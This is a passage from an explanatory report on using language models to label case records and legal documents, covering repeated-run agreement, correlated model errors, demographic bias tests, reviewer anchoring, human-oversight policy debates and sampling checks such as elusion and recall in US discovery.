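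The 80% is also optimistic for an agency that wants all four labels. On the random Boston narratives, the larger Llama model with the custom prompt gave ten negative answers out of ten for alcohol dependence on 94% of narratives, for mental ill health on 93%, and for homelessness and substance misuse on 83% each. Someone has to read a narrative if any of the four labels is in doubt. Depending on how much the doubtful records overlap, the agency could leave 53% to 83% of all narratives unread. At 53%, the review would take about 1,580 hours. The model would also have to produce four million answers, ten for each label on each record.

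### How a daily quota sets the threshold

Reviewers have limited time each day to read new records. Relins and colleagues found that the fewer runs agreed on a label, the less likely it was to match the human one. An agency can therefore have people read fewer records by accepting labels with less agreement, but this leads to more misses. The figures below are invented examples for an agency that receives 1,000 records a day.

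| Negative answers needed to set a record aside | Records set aside | Records to read | Reading time | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 800 | 200 | 6 h 40 min | 8 |
| At least 9 | 860 | 140 | 4 h 40 min | 13 |
| At least 8 | 900 | 100 | 3 h 20 min | 19 |
| At least 6 | 940 | 60 | 2 h | 29 |

An agency with one reviewer who reads for five hours a day can check 150 records at two minutes each. If it accepts the model's label only when all ten answers agree, 200 records a day need review. Accepting labels when at least nine answers agree brings the number within the reviewer's capacity, but the agency then misses 13 cases a day instead of 8. On a busy day with 1,500 records, it would have to accept eight out of ten and would miss nearly 30. On a normal day, the reviewer could read all 200 records by spending a minute and a half on each, but hurried reviewers may rely more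 on the model's label.

In each case the staffing budget determines how many cases are missed, and the agency may never have discussed that number. The agency could instead decide how many misses it can accept, use a hand-labelled sample to find the threshold that achieves this, and then work out how many reviewers it needs.

### Errors that every run makes

Running a model more times removes only the errors that vary from run to run. Suppose 100 records describe someone who is homeless. In 90 of them, each run has an 80% chance of detecting this. In the other ten, the officer has written that the person is "staying with friends since the fire", and the model always takes this for a visit. A single run misses about 28 of the 100. With ten runs, the chance that every run misses a given one of the 90 is about one in ten million, so the filter almost certainly finds all 90. It would still miss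 the other ten even after a hundred runs, and the agreement signal would rate them among the safest negatives because every run gives the same answer.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how far a model's consistency can differ from its accuracy. Students in a graduate course asked several models very difficult multiple-choice science questions, 50 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of its results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A smaller version of the model was less consistent and about as accurate. Reading an 81-word police report is much easier than answering these questions, so the error rate does not carry over to case records, but the experiment shows that agreement alone is not a measure of accuracy.

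One possible remedy is to use a second model. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026), two models from different companies transcribe entries from French medical directories of the late nineteenth century. The system accepts an entry if the models agree and sends it to a person if they differ. It also sends people a random sample of the accepted entries. Yi argues that if one model errs 8.7% of the time and the other 4.4%, both will err on the same entry less than 0.4% of the time, but acknowledges that this assumes the errors are independent.

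Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what happens when they are not. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When 15 open models judged whether statements were true, the average correlation between their errors was about 0.25. With that correlation and Yi's error rates, two models would both be wrong 1.8% of the time, nearly five times the rate if their errors were independent. When two models are both wrong about whether a label is present or absent, their answers always match, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. In transcription it usually would, because two models that misread a name seldom misread it in the same way.

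Choosing models from different developers helps only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation between errors, as read from the models' internal states, from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and the share rose slightly with another way of reading the internal states. Better models may not solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Adding more models also has limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

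*Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) provides evidence closer to case records. Six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, read police narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. In about 45% of crashes, all six gave the same specific code for how the vehicles collided, and about one in 27 of those unanimous codes differed from the official record. The official record may be wrong in some of these cases, so this is an upper limit on the models' shared errors.

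All six models gave the same label for the lighting at the time of the crash in 99.5% of cases, and that label was nearly always "unknown". The official database recorded the lighting for almost all of these crashes, so the officer usually knew whether it was dark and probably did not mention it in the narrative. If the only choices had been "dark" and "not dark", the models might have unanimously labeled thousands of these crashes "not dark".

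A word search like the Michigan one is an inexpensive extra check on the records a model sets aside, and it is useful because it makes different mistakes from the model. An agency could send a reviewer any unanimous negative that contains a word such as "shelter" or "detox". The search would still miss a record that describes someone staying with friends since a fire but uses none of the search words.

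### Changing race and sex in the text

A filter that works less well for one group of people is hard to notice, because nobody reads the records it sets aside. Relins and colleagues checked for this problem with a counterfactual test, which changes only one detail in a text and labels the text again. Any consistent difference in the labels must come from that detail.

The researchers took 100 Boston narratives, each about one clearly identifiable person. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each narrative in 15 versions, combining three descriptions of sex (male, female or unstated) with five of race (Black, White, Hispanic, Asian or unstated). They then labelled the 1,500 versions with all the models and prompts and compared how often each version received a positive or inconclusive label.

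The effects of stating a person's race or sex were very small, and few remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The largest was 5.4 percentage points, when the small Llama model labeled alcohol dependence for Asian people. The larger Llama model flagged homelessness two to three points less often when the text named any race than when it named none. GPT-4o flagged alcohol dependence 2.8 points less often for Black people than for people of unstated race, and two points more often for men than for people of unstated sex.

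A 2.8-point drop would mean 280 fewer flags per 10,000 similar narratives, which an agency would want to know about. The effect would probably be smaller in practice because the researchers chose narratives in which the vulnerabilities were common.

The test detects only bias that the model adds when it reads a person's race or sex. It cannot detect bias in the officer's own wording, because all 15 versions keep that wording.

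### Care records in London

The same kind of test gave a different result when models wrote summaries. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people receiving care from a London council. Llama 3 rewrote each description with the gender reversed. Rickman left out texts that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and words. Llama 3, Google's Gemma and two older models, BART and T5, then summarised both versions.

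Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women in tone, topics or choice of words. Gemma did. Its summaries for men used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health, although the original texts contained the same words for both. Some individual words differed much more:

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 18 | 1 |
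| "unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "complex" | 167 | 105 |

For one pair of texts with the same facts, Gemma described Mr Smith as an 84-year-old man living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, but Mrs Smith as independent and able to maintain her personal care "despite her limitations".

Rickman also checked whether the models had invented conditions for men. In about 1.6 million opportunities to add a medical term that was missing from the original, the models did so 18 times. Gemma was therefore mostly leaving things out of the women's summaries.

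The Boston test recorded only whether the label changed, so it could not have picked up most of these differences. Two summaries can both support the label "needs care" but give very different impressions of how urgent the need is. Agencies that use a model to condense files before a person or another model labels them should therefore test the summaries as well as the labels. They should also test the particular model they intend to use, since Llama 3 and Gemma behaved very differently despite being similar in size and age.

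Rickman did not measure whether the wording changed how much care anyone received. But council staff use such records to help decide how quickly to act. For one hospital admission after a fall, a care manager who read only Gemma's summaries would learn that the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that the woman had had "subsequent health complications".

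## Experiments on people who review a model's labels

Sending doubtful records to a person helps only if that person notices the model's mistakes. Reviewers often see the model's label before forming their own view. This can cause anchoring as well as automation bias. In anchoring, the first answer a person sees shifts their later judgements towards it, regardless of who supplied it.

### How people respond to a suggested label

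In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community health, choosing from 20 themes. One group worked unaided, and three groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. Of those three, one saw a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the suggested answers already highlighted on the form.

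| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least 3 of 5 people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that at least 4 of 5 also chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4's labels that all 5 also chose | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions did not save time, although people probably spent some of the extra seconds on an added question that asked them to rate the suggestions. People with suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task than the unaided group. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as that group, so they were probably paying attention. People also often adopted the suggestions when nothing on the screen mentioned AI, which points to anchoring more than to a special trust in machines.

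The suggestions changed what a researcher would have concluded from the labels. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 excerpts. Workers who saw the plain list of suggestions found it in 19, which made it one of the more common reasons for getting vaccinated.

The experiment can't show that the assisted labels were worse, because unaided workers often disagreed with one another and GPT-4's suggestions may sometimes have helped people notice a theme they had overlooked. The workers were not experts, and a child-protection specialist might be more likely to reject a poor suggestion.

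In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon-dioxide figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, a task with clear right answers. Some participants had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they accepted more wrong figures than the others did. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect. An agency that requires a written reason only when a reviewer overrides the model gives its staff the same incentive to agree.

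A person's attitude to AI, measured in a survey a week earlier, was the strongest predictor of performance. Sceptics caught more errors, and people who favoured automation relied too heavily on the suggestions. But the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may simply have been more careful people.

### Scoring a model against labels it helped to make

Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels people made unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had read its suggestions. Llama 3.1's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was scored against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the increases came entirely from differences in the human labels.

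Suppose a model mislabels a share *e* of records, and reviewers who see its labels catch a share *c* of the mistakes and never change a correct label. The model's error rate, measured against the reviewed labels, is then *e* × *c*. If the model is wrong on 10% of records and reviewers catch 30% of its mistakes, the measured error rate is 3%, and an agency would report 97% accuracy instead of 90%.

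A reviewer catch rate of 30% is realistic for some work. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians reviewing them caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether wrong statements or omissions.

A perfect score from a reviewer who has seen the model's labels is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. When a reviewer finds no errors in 100 labels, the true error rate is probably below 3% if the reviewer catches every error, but it could be nearly 10% if the reviewer catches only 30% of them. The perfect precision on alcohol and opioids in the Midwestern child-welfare study is uncertain for this reason, because the reviewer knew the model's answers. Agreement between several reviewers doesn't remove the uncertainty if they all saw the same suggestion.

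For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators corrected a model's emotion labels on 40 pieces of text and agreed with those labels 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then had them label text without seeing the model's answers, but went back to having the model's labels corrected for another 160 pieces.

### Letting a model replace some human labels

In confidence-based triage, people review only the records that the model labels with low confidence. Yi cites work by Shuohang Wang and colleagues (2021) in which this approach cut labelling costs by 50% to 96%.

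*Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) tested a more cautious version on ten tasks, such as judging whether a summary of code is accurate. Several people had already rated each item. The researchers replaced one person's rating with GPT-4's, starting with the items on which GPT-4 gave its answer the highest probability. They stopped when agreement among the ratings differed significantly from agreement among people alone. By this standard, GPT-4 could replace 9% to 33% of the human work. The table shows five of the tasks, with agreement measured by a coefficient similar to kappa.

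| Task | Ratings per item | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and models | Human work saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the code summary accurate? | 3 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 33% |
| Are two summaries similar? | 3 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 16.5% |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 11 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 9% |
| Does a sentence state a cause? | 2 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 30% |
| Did a change fix a software warning? | 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 25% |

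The saving depends heavily on how many people rated each item. Replacing one of three ratings per item saves 33%, and replacing one of 11 saves 9%. An agency that has one person read each record has no duplicate rating to replace. Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could replace all the human raters on the items where it was most confident. On most tasks, it sometimes contradicted the majority of human raters even on the tenth of items where it was most confident, and Ahmed and colleagues advise against replacing people entirely.

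Their test for a safe replacement is also lenient. On software warnings, people agreed with each other far more than with the models, yet GPT-4 could supply half of one person's ratings without a statistically significant change in agreement. With small samples, such as the 40 items on variable names, even a large drop in agreement may not be significant.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, probably because the second system's confidence better predicted its mistakes.

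### Showing people two conflicting outputs

Yi's "double triangle" for French medical directories sends text to a reviewer when two models disagree. The reviewer sees the original page and both readings, so there is no single suggestion to accept. Yi ran two such systems side by side, each with its own pair of models and its own reviewer, and a final reviewer settled any differences between them.

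One test page listed 76 doctors, with about 380 fields such as names and addresses. The two reviewers corrected 70 and 100 fields, and the final reviewer corrected 16. The final text had errors in 0.3% of its words, compared with 4% to 14% for the individual models. The comparison between systems also revealed that one reviewer had accidentally left all the fields for one doctor blank.

Yi argues that seeing two outputs reduces anchoring but did not compare this design with a single suggestion. One remaining error shows a limit of the design. The directory had hyphenated the name "Taibout" across two lines. In one system, both models read it as "Taitbout", so no person reviewed it. In the other, one model read "Taitbout" and the other "Taihout", and the reviewer chose "Taitbout" despite having the page to consult.

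When two models disagree about whether a label is present or absent, they cannot both be wrong. The design may therefore suit case labels better than transcription, as long as the models rarely make the same mistake. Yi had people check 60 fields on which the models had agreed. They found no errors, but with so small a sample, the true error rate could still be almost 5%.

### Rare errors and hurried reviewers

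As models improve, reviewers have fewer mistakes to find. The table describes a reviewer who opens 60 randomly chosen records a day and catches 30% of the wrong labels.

| Model's error rate | Wrong labels per day | Days with no wrong label | Wrong labels caught in a five-day week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | under 1% | 9 |
| 5% | 3 | 5% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 55% | 0.9 |
| 0.2% | 0.12 | 89% | 0.2 |

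At three minutes per record, reviewers read for less than two hours per mistake caught when the model's error rate is 10%, and for about 17 hours when it is 1%. The more accurate model is still preferable, because it leaves 10 wrong labels in 1,000 without review, while the less accurate one leaves 70 after review. But review improves the more accurate model's labels only slightly, and an agency that keeps paying for review may attribute the model's accuracy to it.

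The table probably overstates the reviewer's performance, because labellers tend to miss positives when they are rare. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, where one image in ten was positive, individual labellers missed more than half of the positives. Taking a majority vote makes a miss rate that high worse. If five people each independently miss 55% of the positives, their majority vote misses about 59%.

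Finding a mistake may make reviewers more attentive, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They fixed 12 of 24 defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, but an effect that fades this fast would do little for a reviewer who comes across a wrong label every other day. Participants also remained confident after missing a defect.

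Beck and colleagues cite research by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which anchoring grew stronger when people had less time to decide. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a clearer screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors sooner and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

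### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can defend an unreliable tool by pointing out that a person has the last word, which lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. In *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (Ford School, 2025), Green adds that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

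Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The public would have to review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the tool.

Green acknowledges some evidence to the contrary. Staff who screen child-welfare reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's wrong scores. They could consult the allegations too, which gave them a reason to doubt the score. Green also accepts that people can do better if they make their own judgement before seeing the advice.

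Imperfect review may still be worthwhile. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of cases in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target for payment errors. When staff also did ordinary reviews, which cover cases the AI had not flagged, 24 did. Cutting the AI's detection rate to 60% gave almost the same results, with 17 jurisdictions reaching the target without ordinary reviews and 25 with them, so an agency has as much reason to measure its reviewers as its model. The simulation assumes these correction rates and does not test whether real reviewers achieve them.

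These replies weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but Green's point about legitimacy depends on what an agency would do without an oversight rule. If it would use the tool anyway, weak review is better than none. If the promise of review gets the tool approved, people may be worse off than if the agency had not adopted the tool. Experiments on reviewers do not show which case holds, because that depends on how agencies and legislators make decisions.

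### How well social workers predict without a model

People who review a model's labels poorly may not judge well without the model either. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025) compared 581 social workers in England with ChatGPT 3.5 on 12 anonymised referrals from one local authority. For each referral, both estimated the probability of later events, such as a child protection plan or the child coming into care.

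The researchers used Brier scores, which add up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 2. ChatGPT averaged 0.42 and the social workers 0.49, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.50 on a yes-or-no question and 0.75 on the questions with four possible answers, so the average social worker did better than guessing.

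Wilkins and Benett report that ChatGPT beat the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals. On one of the 11, their detailed results give ChatGPT and the social workers the same average score, 0.34, but give the best individual social worker 0.40. Lower scores are better, and the best score cannot be worse than the average, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Individual social workers' scores varied much more than the averages suggest, from 0.22 for the most accurate to 1.55 for the least. Part of such a spread is what *Unwanted variability in child welfare decision making* calls noise, meaning differences between judgements that should be the same. Averaging several people's forecasts reduces noise, and under this scoring rule the averaged forecast always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. ChatGPT's small lead over a typical social worker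 might therefore disappear against the averaged forecast of a small group.

The study tested forecasts rather than labels. Many of the questions asked what the authority would do next, so a good score partly reflects knowledge of local practice. The social workers were volunteers, and the researchers asked ChatGPT each question only once. They used version 3.5, which is very old, and current models would probably do better. The results don't support assuming that the person checking a model is more accurate than the model, especially if the agency hasn't tested that person.

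### Designing a review that finds errors

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or makes conceptual arguments. The experiments on reviewing suggestions did not involve caseworkers checking labels on their own agency's records, so an agency should test any review design on its own staff.

The most direct protection against anchoring is a blind first reading, in which the reviewer labels the record before seeing the model's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which classifies speakers from what they say in several languages, used this method. The model could still help afterwards. Human annotators had overlooked an Italian speaker's complaint that something did not look vegetarian, but the model identified it as a clue that the speaker was vegetarian. Blind reading takes as long as labelling without a model,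 so an agency would probably use it for reference labels, audit samples and records on which several runs of the model disagree.

A blind reading also gives the agency two separate labels for the same record, and it can send only the disagreements to someone else. Suppose a caseworker misses 15% of real cases and the model misses 10%. If their errors are independent, both miss 1.5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found between models, both miss about 4%. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) used a model as a third annotator beside two people to classify job advertisements. A second model is a less reliable substitute for the person. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models checking clinical notes were poor at noticing omissions, and none of five types of remedy solved the problem.

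An agency can measure its reviewers with seeded errors, which are wrong labels that it inserts and then removes before they take effect. Suppose it puts three among the 60 records each reviewer checks daily. If a reviewer catches 20 of the 60 seeded errors over 20 working days, the catch rate is about one in three, give or take 12 percentage points. If the same reviewer also corrected four of the model's real errors, there were probably about 12 in total, of which eight remain. This assumes that seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the agency should copy them from mistakes the model has actually made. Frequent seeding may also keep reviewers alert, given how quickly attention faded in *Looks Fine to Me*.

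The evidence for protected time is less direct. People who found defects in that study tended to spend longer on the task, but finding a defect may itself take longer. An agency could use seeded errors to test different daily quotas. With a 1% error rate, a reviewer who caught 30% of errors when reading 60 records a day and 50% when reading 40 would find slightly more errors at the smaller quota, 0.20 a day compared with 0.18.

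## Sampling checks in lawsuits and property-deed review

An agency that tests its reviewers with blind readings or planted errors usually designs the check itself and can drop it when work piles up. In a US lawsuit, the opposing side has an interest in the check and a judge can enforce it. In California's programme for removing racist clauses from property deeds, a statute requires a lawyer to review every change. In both the lawsuits and the deed programme, people check a machine's labels before they take effect.

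### Document review and predictive coding

In a US civil lawsuit, each side can request documents that bear on the dispute, a stage called discovery (disclosure in England). The side that holds the documents decides which ones match the request, which lawyers call "responsive", and hands them over, apart from protected material such as its lawyers' advice. A company may hold millions of emails, so it often hires contract lawyers to read and label them. The other side does not see the documents marked as not responsive, so it cannot easily tell whether they include an email that would help its case.

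Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer who signs a discovery response certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports it. The rule has never required that lawyer to read every document, as ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out.

In technology-assisted review (TAR), also called predictive coding, lawyers label a sample of documents, and a statistical model learns from their labels to rank the rest. People read the documents it ranks highly and leave many of the others unread. Andrew Peck, then a federal magistrate judge in New York, issued the first opinion approving the method in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Peck recalls in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) that the approval depended on a reasonable process, quality control and a cost proportionate to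 the case. Two more of his opinions, the last in 2016, made the method routine and left the choice of method to the side producing the documents.

### A validation protocol step by step

Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about alleged price-fixing by chicken producers, ordered a check that each side had to run when it believed its review was finished. Gilbert was the magistrate judge. Maura Grossman, a lawyer and researcher, supervised the process as special master, an expert whom a court appoints to manage part of a case. The check works as follows when a side has used TAR:

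1. The producing side sorts its collection into three piles: documents marked relevant, documents that a person read and marked irrelevant, and documents that the software excluded and nobody read.
2. It draws a random sample from each pile, with 500 documents marked relevant, 500 marked irrelevant and 2,000 never read.
3. It mixes the 3,000 documents together and removes any sign of which pile they came from.
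4. A lawyer who knows the case labels all 3,000.
5. The producing side scales up the results to estimate how many relevant documents each pile contains, and calculates recall.
6. It gives the other side and the special master a table of the 3,000 labels, the recall estimate, and a copy of each relevant document that the review had missed, unless legal privilege protects it.
7. The two sides discuss whether the review is substantially complete. If it is not, the review continues and they repeat the check as needed. The special master settles disagreements, and either side can ask the court to overrule the decision.

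A review done entirely by people gets the same check, a sample of 2,500 documents from those marked irrelevant. The judge therefore did not assume that human labels were more reliable than a machine's.

The figures below are an invented example for a collection of 200,000 documents.

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 20,000 | 500 | 450 | 18,000 |
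| Read and marked irrelevant | 30,000 | 500 | 25 | 1,500 |
| Never read | 150,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 3,000 |

The review found 18,000 of an estimated 22,500 relevant documents, so its recall is 80%, give or take about four percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unread documents, where each relevant document in the sample represents 75 others.

The order describes an estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but not as sufficient proof of one. The parties must also look at what the review missed. Missing forty copies of an industry newsletter matters less than missing one email in which a manager proposes a price to a competitor.

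Mixing the samples guards against the anchoring and automation bias found in experiments on reviewers, because the lawyer cannot see how each document was labeled. But the lawyer works for the producing side, which benefits when doubtful documents from the discard piles are marked irrelevant. The other side gets copies only of the missed documents that this lawyer marked relevant, so it cannot check the rest. In a 2025 case against Uber, the court allowed more checking. According to JD Supra's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases*, it let Uber look at samples of the plaintiffs' social media activity, see which items their lawyers had marked relevant, and negotiate over the ones it disputed.

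The recall estimate also covers only the documents that remain after any keyword search. If a search kept three quarters of the relevant documents, a review with 80% recall would find 60% of all the relevant documents. Gilbert's order addresses this risk separately by letting the requesting side propose search terms and name people whose email it wants reviewed without a keyword filter.

### The elusion rate

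The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. In the example, it is 2% for the unread pile (40 of 2,000) and an estimated 2.5% for both discard piles together (4,500 of 180,000).

A small sample can show that the elusion rate is low. If 1% of the discards were relevant, a random 300 would contain no relevant document only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so finding none is good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Among 80,000 discards, however, a rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 800 relevant documents. As with the filter for police records, how serious that is depends on the total number of relevant documents.

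Opposing sides often argue about sample size. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), as Sidley, a US law firm, reports, the plaintiffs proposed a confidence level of 98% with a margin of two percentage points, and the defendants proposed 95% with a margin of five. The usual formula for the number of documents is

n = z² × 0.25 / e²

where e is the margin and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.33 for 98%. The plaintiffs' proposal works out at about 3,400 documents and the defendants' at about 385. The two sides also disagreed on whether to measure recall or elusion.

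That choice can matter more than the sample size, because the elusion rate depends heavily on prevalence, which lawyers call richness. In July 2026 the two sides in *James v. Cerebras Systems* agreed that the elusion rate of any AI review should not exceed 3%. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that they would measure it at 95% confidence with a margin of two points, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents by the formula above. If only 2% of a collection is relevant, a review that discarded every document would have an elusion rate of 2% and would pass, so a limit on elusion is useful only alongside an estimate of recall. Collections with so few relevant documents are common. The email collection that researchers used to establish TAR's effectiveness had between 0.3% and 1.5% relevant documents, depending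 on the topic.

### Tests of language models as reviewers

Lawyers using a language model can write a prompt describing what counts as relevant, as in the research coding of court opinions, instead of labelling examples. One such tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, gives a recommendation for each document, with reasons and cited passages from the document.

Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, tested aiR on 1,600 documents from a client's earlier legal matter. It had a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%, measured against human reviewers' labels. Its results were more mixed at identifying which issue in the case a document concerned.

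Keeling, Mangum and two co-authors published a harder test in June 2026 for the law firm Redgrave, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. According to their account in Conventus Law, a document had to contain evidence bearing on compliance with federal obligations to count as relevant. Mentioning opioids or drug promotion was not enough. They compared aiR with a 24-person team that read documents in an order chosen by older software, according to Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*. An independent expert labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant.

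| Method | Marked relevant, of 1,000 | Recall | Precision | Elusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no human check | 224 | 88% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Older software and 24 reviewers | 120 | 64% | 39% | 3.0% |

The figures in the second and last columns follow from the published recall and precision. Both methods would have met the limit agreed in *Cerebras*, though one missed 12% of the relevant documents and the other 36%.

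The tool's precision fell from 85% in the earlier test to 29% in the Redgrave test, but this does not necessarily mean that it read the documents less accurately. It marked about 17% of the irrelevant documents in the Redgrave test as relevant. With the same error rates, its precision would have been about 84% if half the documents had been relevant.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), who analyzed data shared by Redgrave, object in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* that the comparison mixes two different tasks. In the older method, a document had to pass both the software and a contract lawyer, while nobody checked the language model's positive labels. When contract lawyers had the final say in both methods, recall was 64% for the older software and 59.5% for the language model. When the software or model decided alone, recall was 97% and 88%, respectively.

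The last comparison makes the older software look better than it is. To reach 97%, it would have handed over 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, and more than nine in ten of those would have been irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman accept that this would be disproportionate. They have better evidence for another method, which learned from 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels and then labelled the collection. It matched the language model at both of that model's settings and ran in seconds on an ordinary computer. Cormack and Grossman invented this method, which is a reason for others to repeat the test, but the result suggests that once people have labelled some examples, a trained model that is cheap to run can do as well as an expensive general one.

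The study covers a single legal matter, and Redgrave has not published its prompts. The opioid litigation also attracted so much press coverage that a language model's training data may have included information about the case.

The contract lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert marked relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the contract lawyers marked relevant. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents both people marked relevant divided by the number that either did.

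| Pair of labellers | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Expert and contract lawyers | 0.32 |
| Expert and language model, lenient setting | 0.28 |
| Expert and language model, strict setting | 0.42 |
| Two professional reviewers, earlier studies | 0.16–0.35 |
| One expert at two different times, earlier study | 0.60–0.81 |

On its strict setting, the language model agreed with the expert more closely than the contract lawyers did. The contract lawyers rejected a third of the documents the expert considered relevant, so any method that gave them the final say could have had a recall of at most about 66%. A sampling check could therefore find recall below the 70% to 80% in Gilbert's order because two lawyers read the request differently, even if nobody overlooked anything.

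Lawyers have a strong financial reason to use language models for document review. Relativity, which sells the tool tested in the Redgrave study, reports in *Putting Gen AI to the Test* that it cut attorney time by about 98%. In Robinson's *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, 18 of the 23 respondents who priced review by both language models and lawyers put the language models in a lower price band per document.

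### What courts have required

In January 2026, lawyers writing in LegalTech News (*Guardrails Before Greenlights*) did not expect language models to replace much of the traditional relevance review that year. Six months later, in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a federal court accepted a review in which a language model made the final decision on each document. Peck calls this the first such ruling.

The plaintiffs accuse LinkedIn of monopolising professional networking and overcharging its subscribers. LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow the files of 19 people, then had aiR label the 204,444 documents in the review population. People checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs did not challenge the use of a language model, but they asked the court to stop LinkedIn from filtering with search strings and to make it run aiR on all the files and disclose its elusion estimates, error rates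 and number of human reviewers.

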